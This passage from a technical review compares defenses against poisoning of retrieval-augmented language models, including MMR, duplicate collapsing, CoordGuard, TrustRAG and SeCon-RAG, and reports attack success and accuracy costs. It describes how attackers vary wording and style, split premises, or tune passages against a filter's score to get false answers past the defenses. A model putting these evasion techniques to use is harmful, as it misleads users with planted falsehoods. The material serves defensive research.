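How much the reader could gain from those slots also depends on which passages are available to fill them. On SciFact, the ten passages included at least one relevant passage for 66.3% of queries without an attack, 64.7% with one poisoned passage and 54.7% with five. Cutting five poisoned passages to one would therefore give the reader a relevant passage for about ten more queries in every hundred on SciFact, and about six more on NFCorpus.

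Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting any passage that contained nearly all the words of the query, with rare words given more weight. At the strictest match, a threshold of 0.95, this reduced exposure to zero on both collections. They note that the rule suits this attack because every poisoned passage repeated the full query. When the poisoned passages contained only four words from each query, exposure at the same threshold was 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus.

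Lower exposure did not always mean a better ranking, so judging a rule by only one of these measures can mislead. On NFCorpus, the threshold of 0.95 removed all the poison, but nDCG@10 was 0.138, lower than the 0.160 of the attacked system with no defense, because the rule also rejected many relevant passages. MMR improved the ranking slightly but did not change exposure, while the word rule lowered exposure but did not improve the ranking.

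### What a reader answered with the same kinds of rule

Li and colleagues compared their filter, CoordGuard, with MMR and with collapsing by cosine similarity, and included a reader in the test. They used the three planted variants and five slots described earlier. The success rates below cover only the 3,764 exposed cases from four runs on Natural Questions.

The undefended system gave the attacker's answer on 57.6% of them. With MMR or cosine collapsing, the rate was still between 54.3% and 57.2%.

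Part of the reason is that a single false passage can mislead the reader, so freeing slots does little. All three variants reached the reader on 56% of the exposed questions. Based on the controlled test with one, two and three poisoned passages, a perfect one-slot limit should have lowered attack success to about 50% to 52%. MMR and cosine collapsing did not lower it that far, so they must also have let through more than one variant on many questions.

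The three variants were similar enough in meaning to support one another, but often not similar enough to trigger a duplicate rule or incur much of a penalty under MMR. Li and colleagues call such passages dense inliers, meaning they form a tight group near the question. Filters that look for outliers therefore also fail. A filter that removed passages with low relevance eliminated all the poison in only 8% of attacks, and one that removed isolated passages did so in 17%.

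Improving the retriever reduced the attack's success more than either diversity rule did. In a separate set of four runs, Li and colleagues re-ranked the pool with a model that processes the question and passage together. With no other defense, the attack's success fell from 55.8% to 47.0%. The new ranker scored relevance differently, which appears to have favored the legitimate passages, but it did not penalize repetition.

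In both studies, MMR left most of the attack in place, though the attacks differed. Sung and colleagues attached prompt-injection text to a copy of the query and gave the attacker up to five of ten slots. Li and colleagues used ordinary false statements and gave the attacker up to three of five slots.

Neither study reports how many slots the poisoned passages held after MMR, and each gives results for only one MMR setting. A lower λ might have freed more slots but made the retrieved passages less relevant. The studies also did not assign the planted passages to publishers, so their results cannot be used to evaluate per-source caps.

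### Removing the whole group

MMR and near-duplicate collapsing are both based on the assumption that one passage from a repetitive group should be kept. CoordGuard instead deletes every passage in a tight group close to the question, because the group may be an attack.

The filter works on the passages the retriever has chosen. For each pair, it multiplies the two passages' similarity by the lower of their relevance scores, so a pair scores highly only if both passages are close to the question. It then finds the products' median and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. The filter links any pair whose product is more than one MAD above the median, and passages connected by links form a group.

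CoordGuard scores each group by multiplying its average similarity, its average relevance and log(1 + n), where n is the number of passages in the group. The last factor raises the scores of larger groups. CoordGuard then removes the group with the highest score and keeps single, unlinked passages.

The MMR example with variants at 0.65 similarity shows the difference. Suppose the reader now takes five passages, with the same relevances and similarities as before: P1, P2 and P3 from the attacker and L1 and L2 from legitimate sources. The median product is 0.440 and the MAD is 0.011.

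| Pair | Similarity | Lower relevance | Product | MADs above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.579 | 12.6 |
| P3 with P1 or P2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.572 | 12.0 |
| L1 and L2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.468 | 2.5 |
| L1 with any P | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.440 | 0 |
| L2 with any P | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.429 | −1.0 |

The filter puts the three poisoned passages in one group and the two legitimate ones in another. With natural logarithms, the poisoned group scores 0.80 and the legitimate group 0.52, so CoordGuard deletes P1, P2 and P3, and the reader receives L1 and L2. In the three-slot version of this example, MMR with λ at 0.7 filled every slot with poisoned passages.

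The legitimate pair, L1 and L2, also passed the threshold easily. If the attacker's passages had not formed a stronger group, CoordGuard might have deleted L1 and L2 instead, because it has no information about which group is accurate.

Li and colleagues measured what happens when the system treats the selected group in different ways.

| Treatment of the selected group | Attack success |
|---|---|
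| Leave it in place | 57.6% |
| Keep its most central passage | 48.8% |
| Keep that passage and refill from the ranking | 45.3% |
| Delete the whole group | 16.7% |

Results differ by about 30 percentage points between keeping one passage from a group and deleting the whole group. This fits the controlled test, where the first poisoned passage caused most of the damage. Refilling with random passages gave 42.7%, slightly better than the ordinary refill, which uses the next passages in the ranking. Those passages are close to the question, so they are more likely to resemble the deleted group or belong to it.

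CoordGuard deletes an average of about 2.4 or 2.5 of the five passages. To test whether deleting that much text by any rule would work as well, Li and colleagues deleted the same number of passages for each question in other ways. On the questions where a group had formed, attack success was 13.8% with CoordGuard, 46.9% with random deletion and 57.1% when the least relevant passages were deleted first. Deleting the least relevant passages is counterproductive against poison that the attacker wrote to look relevant.

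The exact scoring formula mattered much less. Deleting the largest group gave 14.4%, and choosing the group by relevance alone gave 12.8%. Most of the benefit comes from finding groups of similar passages near the question and deleting one completely.

CoordGuard works best when several poisoned passages reach the reader. In the controlled test, it held attack success to 8.1% with three poisoned passages and 6.7% with two, but to 21.3% with one, because a single poisoned passage cannot form a group by itself. Applying a one-passage limit before CoordGuard could therefore make it less effective by removing the repetition it needs to detect the attack.

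The gains carried over to other set-ups. On HotpotQA, deleting the group cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader on Natural Questions, it cut success from 52.8% to 14.5%. When the planted variants also had to pass the BM25 stage, success fell from 51.3% to 17.8%. None of the readers had more than 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a much stronger reader would gain.

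CoordGuard often blocked the attacker's answer without restoring the correct one. Across the four main runs, deleting the group raised accuracy under attack only from 15.8% to 20.0%. Among the questions on which the attack had succeeded without the filter, the reader gave a different wrong answer on 60.8% and no answer on 6.0%. For many users, a different wrong answer is little better than the attacker's. The filter also substantially lowers accuracy on unpoisoned questions when it deletes a group on nearly every question. A milder version deletes the group only when its score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set so that a fifth of unpoisoned questions would exceed it, attack success was 33.1%.

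### Clustering defenses

TrustRAG also looks for suspicious groups, but it first clusters the retrieved passages with K-means, which assigns each passage to the nearest cluster center. It then filters out passages from a cluster that looks like a coordinated attack. A second stage uses the model's knowledge from training to help resolve conflicts with the remaining passages.

Li and colleagues ran both versions on the same questions as CoordGuard. Attack success was 31.3% with the first stage alone and 27.0% with both stages. These rates are far lower than those with MMR or cosine collapsing, but clearly higher than CoordGuard's 16.7%. On HotpotQA, the first stage alone reduced attack success from 73.5% to 42.9%.

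*RAGSentinel* (2026) reports lower attack success rates for TrustRAG. It tested mixtures of two attacks, most of which included the one from *PoisonedRAG*, on three question sets with three reader models. Across the 27 combinations, the attacks succeeded on 39% to 82% of questions without a defense and on 8% to 23% with TrustRAG. The largest reduction, from 80% to 9%, was on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, for a mixture that included the *PoisonedRAG* attack.

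These rates are not directly comparable with those from Li and colleagues because the attacks and readers differ, but TrustRAG cut attack success by at least two fifths in both studies. Clustering can evidently detect variants that a fixed near-duplicate threshold misses, at least when attackers have not written them to evade clustering.

In the version of SeCon-RAG that Li and colleagues tested, the system split the passages into two clusters and kept the more self-consistent one. This makes sense if accurate passages agree and false ones contradict one another, but several passages written to support the same false answer may be the most consistent group. In the worked example, the average similarity is 0.65 among the poisoned passages (P1, P2 and P3) and 0.60 between the legitimate ones, so SeCon-RAG would keep the poisoned passages and the reader would receive no legitimate ones.

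Li and colleagues compared SeCon-RAG with CoordGuard and GRADA on 977 exposed questions from one run. GRADA re-ranks passages using a graph of how similar they are to one another, and its α setting controls how much their relevance to the question also counts.

| Defense | Treatment of similar passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard | Deletes the highest-scoring group | 15.3% |
| GRADA, α = 0 | Ranks by the similarity graph alone | 24.5% |
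| GRADA, α = 1 | Gives relevance the most weight | 35.2% |
| SeCon-RAG | Keeps the more consistent cluster | 40.7% |

SeCon-RAG was the weakest of the three but still did better than no defense. Part of the improvement probably comes from cases where only one variant reaches the reader. The legitimate passages may then form the more consistent cluster, and keeping that cluster removes the poison. GRADA got steadily worse as relevance was given more weight, because passages an attacker writes for a particular question usually score higher on relevance than legitimate ones. MMR lets in more variants at a high λ for the same reason.

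Chen and colleagues found a much smaller gap between SeCon-RAG and TrustRAG when they used more varied passages on HotpotQA. With the Contriever retriever, SeCon-RAG reduced attack success from 86–91% to 17–34%, and TrustRAG reduced it to 21–41%. Poisoned passages filled nearly all five slots, so there was hardly a clean cluster to keep. The improvement must have come largely from parts of the two systems other than clustering, such as the ways they resolve conflicts or use the model's own knowledge. The test from Li and colleagues is more informative about the clustering step.

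Whether a system should delete a tight group or keep it depends on how often legitimate passages agree. If a question has one good source and three planted variants, the tight group is likely to be the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that most questions in Natural Questions come close to this case. If ten independent reports confirm the same fact and the attacker has planted one false passage, the tight group is accurate and deleting it would help the attacker. The system cannot distinguish these cases by similarity alone. It would need evidence from outside the text, such as who published each passage or whether the sources are independent.

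### How scoring can distort a comparison

Defenses change the form of the reader's answers as well as their content, which can affect a comparison. TrustRAG often gives long explanations. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), its answers to unpoisoned questions had a median length of 170.5 words. A test that requires the whole answer to match a short reference would mark many useful replies as wrong, so the paper reports whether a judge considered the answer correct.

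A mistake in the same study made another defense look far too strong. An early version of the software saved only the first line of each final answer from RobustRAG's keyword method, so the scoring program missed false answers that the reader wrote further down. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the program found the attacker's answer 23 times with one poisoned passage and 26 times with five. When the researchers recovered the full answers, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

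Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by telling the reader to reply in a few words. But their text matching still counts a reply that names both the true and false answers as a successful attack, even though a careful user could find the true answer in it. In a separate HotpotQA run, replies named both answers on 21.9% of exposed questions with no defense, 21.9% with MMR, 21.0% with cosine collapsing and 14.0% with CoordGuard.

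## Tests against attackers who vary their passages

An attacker who knows that a system removes repetition can write less repetitive passages. Two studies from 2026 tested this with groups of passages deliberately written in different words or styles to support one false answer. Li and colleagues also attacked their own filter, CoordGuard, in several ways. Varied wording got past simple duplicate filters and weakened TrustRAG, while CoordGuard kept most of its effectiveness.

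### Copies compared with varied wording

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, July 2026) compares two kinds of poisoned group, each with six passages per question. In the first kind, the passages are near-identical copies. In the second, a language model wrote differently worded passages of about 100 words each, and a larger model rejected any group in which three or more passages supported only the correct answer.

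Lee and Kim measured Jaccard similarity on single words, which gives higher scores than the three-word sequences used in the earlier examples. The copies averaged 1.00 and the varied passages 0.27. The table shows how many groups each filter caught in a sample of 500 questions, and how often it matched two legitimate passages on the same topic. The cosine filters used E5, a widely used encoder.

| Filter | Groups of copies caught | Varied groups caught | Legitimate pairs matched |
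|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Cosine, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Cosine, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0% in the first row is largely due to how Lee and Kim chose the groups. They had already applied a limit of 0.60 in an early selection step, so a Jaccard filter at 0.60 had almost nothing left to catch. The result shows that a small language model can write thousands of such groups, but it doesn't show how well a stricter filter would work.

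Rewording passages does much less to hide their similarity from an embedding. At a threshold of 0.95, the cosine filter caught most of the varied groups, so Li and colleagues' remark that such passages defeat cosine filters is true only of very high thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 caught nearly all of the groups but matched almost seven times as many legitimate pairs. These thresholds apply to E5 and may not suit another encoder.

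Of the table's last two columns, one counts groups and the other counts pairs. Five legitimate passages on one topic form ten pairs, so a filter at 0.90 would wrongly match about 1.2 pairs per question on average, and a filter at 0.95 about 0.2. A filter can also catch a group without reducing it to one passage. If only one of a group's 15 pairs exceeds the threshold, near-duplicate collapsing removes one passage and leaves five. Lee and Kim do not report how many passages would remain.

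### How the reader responded

Lee and Kim then fixed the contents of the ten slots in advance, with six poisoned passages, two that supported the correct answer and two others. The reader was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. A reply counted only if it exactly matched an accepted form of an answer.

| Reader's reply | With copies | With varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
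| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varied passages produced the attacker's answer nearly six times as often as copies did, but the Jaccard filter removes only the copies. An operator who tested the filter only on copies would see perfect detection of an attack that rarely worked.

The copies still greatly reduced the reader's accuracy. It answered correctly slightly less often with copies than with varied passages, and without poison it had answered about 45% of the full question set correctly. Collapsing copies could therefore be worthwhile even if the copies seldom produce the attacker's answer. Lee and Kim did not test the reader after collapsing, which would leave one of the six copies in place.

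The study does not establish why copies steered the reader so poorly. The reader may have discounted repeated text. Six copies may also give the attacker only one attempt, since they are all unclear if the original is, while a varied group may need only one or two clear passages. The quality of the passages did matter. In a manual check of 100 released groups, only 76 met a strict test of supporting the attacker's answer, and on those 76 the same reader gave that answer 7.7 points more often than on the full set.

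This comparison used one reader and 500 questions, with six of the ten slots poisoned. The copies were also an extreme case, and Lee and Kim place the passages from *PoisonedRAG* somewhere between the two kinds.

The researchers also let the varied passages compete for slots on the full set of 2,982 questions, although they put these passages straight into the candidate pool. The attacker's passages filled about four of the ten slots on average. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer on about 18% of questions and the correct one on 33% to 35%, compared with 21% and 19% when the attacker's share was fixed at six slots. Fixing the share therefore exaggerated the loss of correct answers more than it exaggerated the attacker's success. The researchers did not test copies this way, so nobody knows how many slots copies would have won.

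### Varying style as well as wording

Divide and Doubt, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, plants five passages per question. Four support the false answer in different document styles and with different contexts. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. Chen and colleagues also limited how much wording any two passages shared.

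The study compared this attack with the one from *PoisonedRAG*, using the same questions, false answers, number of passages and model to write them. The tests covered 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five slots for retrieved passages and three reader models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and not the true one. Neither attack used feedback from the defenses, so the passages were designed to vary but were not tuned to beat a particular filter.

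The table averages the success rates over the three readers, for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

| Defense | HotpotQA, *PoisonedRAG* | HotpotQA, varied | Natural Questions, *PoisonedRAG* | Natural Questions, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 90.67% | 89.67% | 87.67% |
| TrustRAG | 2.33% | 29.00% | 4.00% | 18.33% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.33% | 26.33% | 3.67% | 18.67% |
| RAGuard | 5.67% | 63.67% | 58.33% | 81.00% |
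| RAGDefender | 92.00% | 91.00% | 82.00% | 83.33% |

The two attacks were about equally strong without a defense, so the gap in the TrustRAG row comes from how the defense handled the passages. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG still cut the varied attack's success by about two thirds, but the success rate against it rose to 36.33% when the attacker also had access to the retriever's parameters.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) filters out passages that are too close to the center of their cluster, on the assumption that poisoned passages for one question often have similar phrasing or follow a template. This attack undermines that assumption because passages written in different styles can be far enough from the center to pass the filter.

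The new attack's largest gain on HotpotQA was against RAGuard. RAGuard filters passages by how predictable their text is and by whether they are unusually close to the question, and it does not look for groups. Something besides variety within the group must therefore have helped make the attack stronger.

### What got the passages past the filter

Chen and colleagues used Contriever to measure the average cosine similarity between the five passages for each question. On HotpotQA it was 0.709 for the varied passages and 0.897 for those from *PoisonedRAG*. TrustRAG's threshold of 0.88 lies between the two, which seems to explain the result.

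In the same study, when the attacker could use the retriever's parameters, passages from the *PoisonedRAG* attack had an average similarity of 0.703, slightly lower than that of the varied passages. They still succeeded against TrustRAG only 2.33% of the time, compared with 29.00% for the varied passages, so similarity as Contriever measures it cannot explain the difference.

Shared wording probably matters more, because the filter in these versions of TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG also compares word sequences. Chen and colleagues tested their attack on Qwen2.5-7B with and without limits on overlap. With the limits, 90.5% of the poisoned passages that reached the top five survived the filter, compared with 42.9% without them. The attack's average success rate against the two defenses was 43.6% with the limits and 26.5% without. Its success rate against an undefended system hardly changed, at 93.0%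 with the limits and 94.8% without.

Even when nine in ten poisoned passages got through the filter, the attack succeeded less than half as often as it did on the undefended system, so the later stages of the two defenses must have stopped many attacks.

Overlap limits also explain only part of the attack's strength. Without them, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with about 3% for *PoisonedRAG* on the same reader in the main tests. The passage that casts doubt contributed too, since replacing it with a fifth supporting passage lowered average success across all settings from 64.7% to 57.4%. On HotpotQA, the new attack did better on average even when the attacker planted only one passage and so had no others for it to differ from.

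These comparisons are too rough for differences of a few points between versions of the attack to mean much. With the same reader and overlap limits, average success against the two defenses was 33% in the main tests and 43.6% in the rebuilt version.

### Attacks on filters that delete whole groups

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard against an attack they call premise-splitting, in which three passages give the same false answer but the evidence for it conflicts between passages. If CoordGuard depended on the passages giving consistent evidence, this attack should have defeated it.

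The table includes three other attacks from the same study. In one, the passages were less closely coordinated. In another, the attacker chose passages that lowered CoordGuard's score for the group. In the third, the attacker also chose them for their effect on the reader. The rates cover only exposed questions, and the runs differed in other ways, so rates are best compared within a row.

| Attack | No filter | CoordGuard |
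|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variants | 55.8% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting support | 67.8% | 14.4% |
| Looser coordination | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Chosen to lower the score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
| Chosen for the score and the reader | 74% | 22.5% |

Conflicting support misled the undefended reader more often but made no clear difference to CoordGuard. All three passages still mentioned the subject of the question, so they stayed close to the question and to one another. The filter found a linked group for 94.5% of questions, compared with 92.1% for ordinary variants. Simple paraphrasing did not help the attacker either, with a success rate of 12.0% when the filter was on.

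Looser coordination worked better for attackers. It roughly doubled their attacks' success against CoordGuard, and the undefended reader was still about as easy to mislead. This is probably the attack in the table closest to the one Chen and colleagues designed.

All these figures are for the version of CoordGuard that always deletes a group. The milder version acts only when a group's score exceeds a threshold, so an attacker can try to keep the score below it. When the threshold was set so that 20% of unpoisoned questions would exceed it, passages chosen to lower the score did not make the attack succeed more often. When it was set so that only 5% would exceed it, the same tactic cut the share of attacked questions on which the filter acted from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time.

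Jiao and colleagues ran two similar tests on GuardRAG, which also deletes one suspicious group per question. In the first, the attacker divided five passages into groups of three and two with different meanings. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without the defense and 6% with it. GuardRAG removed 99% of the attacker's passages. If their embeddings had formed two separate groups, it could have removed at most three of the five, or 60%, so nearly all of them must have fallen into one group.

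In the second test, the attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five least concentrated passages that would still rank well. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defense. This is a harder test than Divide and Doubt in one respect, because the attacker could see how the defense responded.

The evidence is mixed on whether varying the passages weakens an attack. *CleanBase* (2026) tests a system that scans the whole corpus for suspiciously similar documents. Attackers who made their documents less similar were harder to detect, but in most cases they also succeeded less often even with no defense. Chen and colleagues found almost no such drop in success, and in the test by Li and colleagues, conflicting support made the attack stronger when there was no defense. The results probably differ partly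 because the attacks create variety in different ways. One of the attacks in *CleanBase* adjusts the text to be close to the question and far from the other documents, and these aims conflict. A language model that plans different styles from the start may avoid much of that conflict.

Defenses can also do well in their designers' adaptive tests and badly elsewhere. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced RAGDefender, tested it against poisoned passages that used synonyms or new sentence structures, formed several separate clusters, or were dissimilar and outnumbered the legitimate ones two to one. It reports that RAGDefender held up much better than existing defenses. But in HotpotQA tests by Chen and colleagues, RAGDefender gave no protection even against the ordinary *PoisonedRAG* attack. Almost all the retrieved passages in those tests were poisoned, so most of what any filter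 kept would have been poisoned.

### Why the results differ

The 14.4% for CoordGuard and the 29.00% for TrustRAG come from tests with different passages and conditions. One important difference is that TrustRAG's similarity threshold was fixed at 0.88, while CoordGuard's depends on the other pairs retrieved for the same question. In the earlier worked example, CoordGuard linked poisoned passages with a similarity of only 0.65.

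A relative threshold can fail too. If the similarity between the poisoned passages in that example falls to 0.52, CoordGuard still deletes them, even though they are less similar to one another than to the legitimate passages. At 0.50, the third poisoned passage drops out of the group. The remaining poisoned pair then scores 0.49 and the legitimate pair 0.52, so CoordGuard deletes the legitimate passages and the reader receives only poisoned ones. Nobody has shown that real variants can differ this much from one another and still rank well, but CoordGuard has no safeguard if they do.

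CoordGuard weights its group score by relevance to the question. When Li and colleagues removed this weighting, attack success rose only from 16.7% to 18.8% in the version that always deletes a group. It rose more in the milder version, from 37.4% to 48.9%, with a threshold that about 5% of unpoisoned questions exceeded.

The number of poisoned passages may matter more than either feature. In a separate run, the attack succeeded against CoordGuard 17.9% of the time when three variants were planted for five slots, and 38.3% when five were planted. If all five retrieved passages are poisoned, the typical pair is also poisoned, so few pairs stand out and CoordGuard may delete only part of the group. The reader also has no legitimate passage to use. Chen and colleagues came close to this situation on HotpotQA, where 98.4% of their planted passages reached the top five.

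| | Lee and Kim | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted per question | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Slots | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Slots poisoned | 6, fixed in advance | About 4.9 on HotpotQA | 1 to 3 |
| Reader size (parameters) | 72 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 7 billion |
| Questions | 500 | 100 per question set | 1,000 in each of four runs |
| Counts as success | Exactly the false answer | False answer without the true one | False answer anywhere |
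| Denominator | All questions | All questions | Exposed questions |

TrustRAG's figure is higher, and the difference in scoring rules doesn't explain why. Chen and colleagues used the stricter rule, so scoring both results by the same rule would probably widen the gap.

In the TrustRAG test, varying the passages raised attack success from 2.33% to 29.00%, but the effect looks larger because the baseline passages were unusually uniform. Lee and Kim point out that passages in the *PoisonedRAG* attack resemble one another partly because they share the text that matches them to the question. Li and colleagues used ordinary variants that were not designed to evade TrustRAG, and these succeeded against it on 27.0% of exposed Natural Questions.

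The most useful missing experiment would test CoordGuard against the passages from Divide and Doubt, with three and then five planted per question. Until then, the results support only the narrower conclusion that CoordGuard worked well against three passages that disagreed about the evidence, and less well against looser coordination or more passages.

### No results for MMR or source caps

Neither Lee and Kim nor Chen and colleagues tested MMR or a per-source cap. Li and colleagues tested MMR and cosine collapsing only against their ordinary variants, and both had little effect. The effect of either defense on passages written to evade it therefore has to be calculated.

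Varying the poisoned passages appears to help an attacker against MMR. In the earlier example with λ at 0.7, poisoned passages took all three slots when their similarity to one another was below about 0.74, but only one when it was above 0.86. Chen and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.709 and 0.897, which fall on either side of that range. The other numbers in the example are invented, so it only illustrates the effect, but it suggests that the change in similarity is large enough to matter.

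Varied wording does not affect a per-source cap, and neither study assigned its passages to publishers.

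## What the rules cost when legitimate passages are similar

Legitimate passages can also be similar. Newspapers reprint the same agency story, companies publish revised versions of their policies, and independent writers report the same fact in much the same terms. The three rules treat these passages as they treat an attacker's, so they can make answers worse even when the corpus contains no poison. How much worse depends largely on why the passages are similar.

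### Five kinds of legitimate similarity

The table assumes a cap of one passage per site.

| Kind of similarity | Near-duplicate collapsing | MMR | Site cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints of one article | Keeps one copy | Pushes later copies down | No effect across different sites |
| Versions of one document | Keeps one, perhaps the outdated one | Pushes the other versions down | Keeps one if they share a site |
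| Records from one template | May merge records about different things | Pushes the other records down | Keeps one record per database |
| Several passages of one document | Little effect unless they overlap heavily | Moderate penalty | Keeps one passage |
| Independent reports of one fact | A low cosine threshold may merge them | Penalizes each report after the first | No effect across different sites |

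Collapsing duplicates works well for reprints. If five newspapers print the same agency story, four of the copies add no evidence, so removing them frees four slots for other passages. A site cap does not remove these copies because each newspaper has its own site.

Users often ask about the detail that differs between versions of a document or between templated records. Someone who asks how a company's leave policy changed needs both versions, which may differ by one number. Someone who asks which of three drugs has the lowest maximum dose needs three entries that share most of their wording and come from one database. Any of the three rules can remove two of those entries.

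Passages from one document usually differ in wording, so a source cap affects them more than deduplication or diversity rules do. If a tax guide states a rule in one passage and an exception in the next, a cap of one passage may give the reader the rule without the exception. The operator can allow that guide two or three passages, but has to know in advance which documents need the higher limit.

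Independent reports are the hardest to handle because they look like an attacker's variants, with different wording and the same claim.

### Accuracy on unpoisoned questions

Researchers do not appear to have measured the harm from the rules separately for each kind. Li and colleagues give overall figures for Natural Questions without poisoning, using the same 7-billion-parameter reader as in their attack tests. CoordGuard appears twice because they ran it with two encoders, e5 and Contriever.

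| Treatment of the retrieved passages | Clean accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | – |
| Collapsing by cosine similarity | 32.8% | 0 |
| MMR | 30.7% | −2.1 points |
| CoordGuard, Contriever | 25.4% | −7.4 points |
| CoordGuard, e5 | 19.2% | −13.6 points |
| No passages, answers from memory | 15.5% | −17.3 points |

Cosine collapsing did not reduce accuracy, probably because it seldom removed a passage that mattered, which would also explain why it did so little against the attack. MMR reduced accuracy by about two points, though the study gives no margin of error for that figure. Deleting whole groups reduced accuracy far more. Retrieval had raised the reader's accuracy 17.3 points above what it achieved from memory alone, and CoordGuard with e5 removed 13.6 of those points.

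The number of deleted passages does not explain this loss. When Li and colleagues deleted the same number of passages at random, accuracy was 24.6%, and when they deleted the least relevant ones, it was 32.9%. Both the true evidence and the poison tend to be among the passages closest to the question, so the passages that an operator can delete without losing accuracy are ones that hardly matter to an attack either.

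Of the questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy, 80% relied on a single source, and CoordGuard had deleted the group containing the only supporting passages. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of these questions, so collapsing copies beforehand would have prevented almost none of the harm. Keeping one passage from each group helps more. The version that kept the most central passage lost 5.1 points of accuracy instead of 13.6, but the attack still largely worked.

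On HotpotQA, CoordGuard with e5 lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how legitimate evidence is distributed. HotpotQA answers usually draw on two articles, so the evidence may be less likely to form one tight group. An operator therefore can't assume that a loss measured on one corpus will be the same on another. The number of slots also matters. In a run on Natural Questions with 20 slots, CoordGuard deleted an average of 15.8 passages per question, and clean accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

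### What a refill can recover

Part of the loss comes from leaving slots empty. When the system kept one central passage from the group and refilled the other slots from the ranking, clean accuracy rose from 27.7% to 32.0%, close to the undefended level. But in the attack tests, this version left most of the attack in place.

Deleting the whole group and then refilling did even better on unpoisoned questions. Where CoordGuard had deleted a legitimate group, accuracy was 14.5% without a refill and 27.9% with one, compared with 21.9% for the undefended system. All three figures describe the same questions, so replacing a tight group with other relevant passages produced more correct answers than leaving it in place. These questions must be harder than those in the main test, because CoordGuard deletes a group on about 90% of unpoisoned questions, and an accuracy of 21.9% on that many could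 not average out to 32.8% overall.

The refill passages in this test came from further down the BM25 ranking, which contained no poison in the main set-up. When Li and colleagues put the poison in the searchable corpus, a question's own planted passages appeared in the refill range about 75% of the time. A real system therefore has to keep a record of deleted passages and exclude them from the refill. When the researchers forced the deleted passages into the refill candidates, an ordinary refill brought poison back at a rate of 75.9%.

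Choosing refill passages that were unlike the deleted group lowered this rate to 9.7%. With a clean source, however, it restored the correct answer on only 23.1% of the questions where the attack had originally succeeded, compared with 40.2% for an ordinary refill. True evidence, like the poison, is similar to the question, so avoiding passages that resemble the poison also means avoiding much of the evidence.

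Another idea was to let the reader answer from memory whenever it could do so correctly, so that deleting passages would do no harm. But the reader's confidence and the consistency of its repeated answers poorly predicted when it could. Accuracy under attack went from 21.6% to at most 21.9%.

A refill can also run out of candidates. The word-overlap filter that Sung and colleagues tested could draw on a pool of 50 passages, but 3.4% to 4.0% of NFCorpus queries still ended with fewer than ten.

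### Evidence for and against diversity

Levy and colleagues tested many combinations of RAG components on 5,132 documents from five public collections, with 93 retrieval queries. On average, MMR lowered nDCG@10 by a relative 3.6%. In a separate test that changed one component at a time, switching MMR off raised nDCG@10 from 0.412 to 0.458, a gain of about 11%. The average loss may be smaller because other components offset some of the damage. They found, for example, that the benefits of adding a reranker and switching off MMR overlapped.

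Levy and colleagues suggest that in a collection focused on one field, similar passages are often the same supporting evidence, so MMR ranks good evidence lower and passages on more distant topics higher. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. The corpus combined medicine, finance, science, debate and general knowledge, and Levy and colleagues write that MMR usually helps on broad, varied collections. The explanation could still hold, because each question concerned only one field and its relevant documents may have resembled one another. The 3.6% is also an average, so MMR may not have lowered the score in every field or pipeline.

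Measuring retrieval by nDCG@10 also puts MMR at a disadvantage. If three documents state the answer, a ranking with all three at the top scores higher than one that puts two unrelated documents between them, even if the reader needs only one statement of the answer. Switching MMR off did not change faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Across 113 pipelines, nDCG@10 and faithfulness were essentially uncorrelated. However, faithfulness does not measure accuracy, since an answer copied from a poisoned passage would also count as faithful. The two-point drop in correct answers on Natural Questions is therefore more direct evidence of how MMR affects users, though it comes from one small reader model.

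However, the refill experiment suggests that more varied passages can improve answers, at least when the replacements are relevant. MMR also improved the ranking somewhat in the attacks by Sung and colleagues, but they report MMR results only under attack, so the study does not show whether MMR would have worsened the ranking on the clean collections.

Diversity should help most when a question needs several facts and near-copies of passages about one of them fill the slots. Even then, it may not help, because MMR might replace the near-copies with the wrong articles, as in the honours-list example from Brouillette and colleagues.

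Corpus size may also matter. When Levy and colleagues enlarged theirs to 200,000 documents, the pipeline that had ranked best at 5,000 and 15,000 fell behind another from 25,000 onward. They did not test MMR alone at each size, so an operator with a large corpus should measure MMR's effect there instead of relying on the 3.6% figure.

### How three true passages can lose to two false ones

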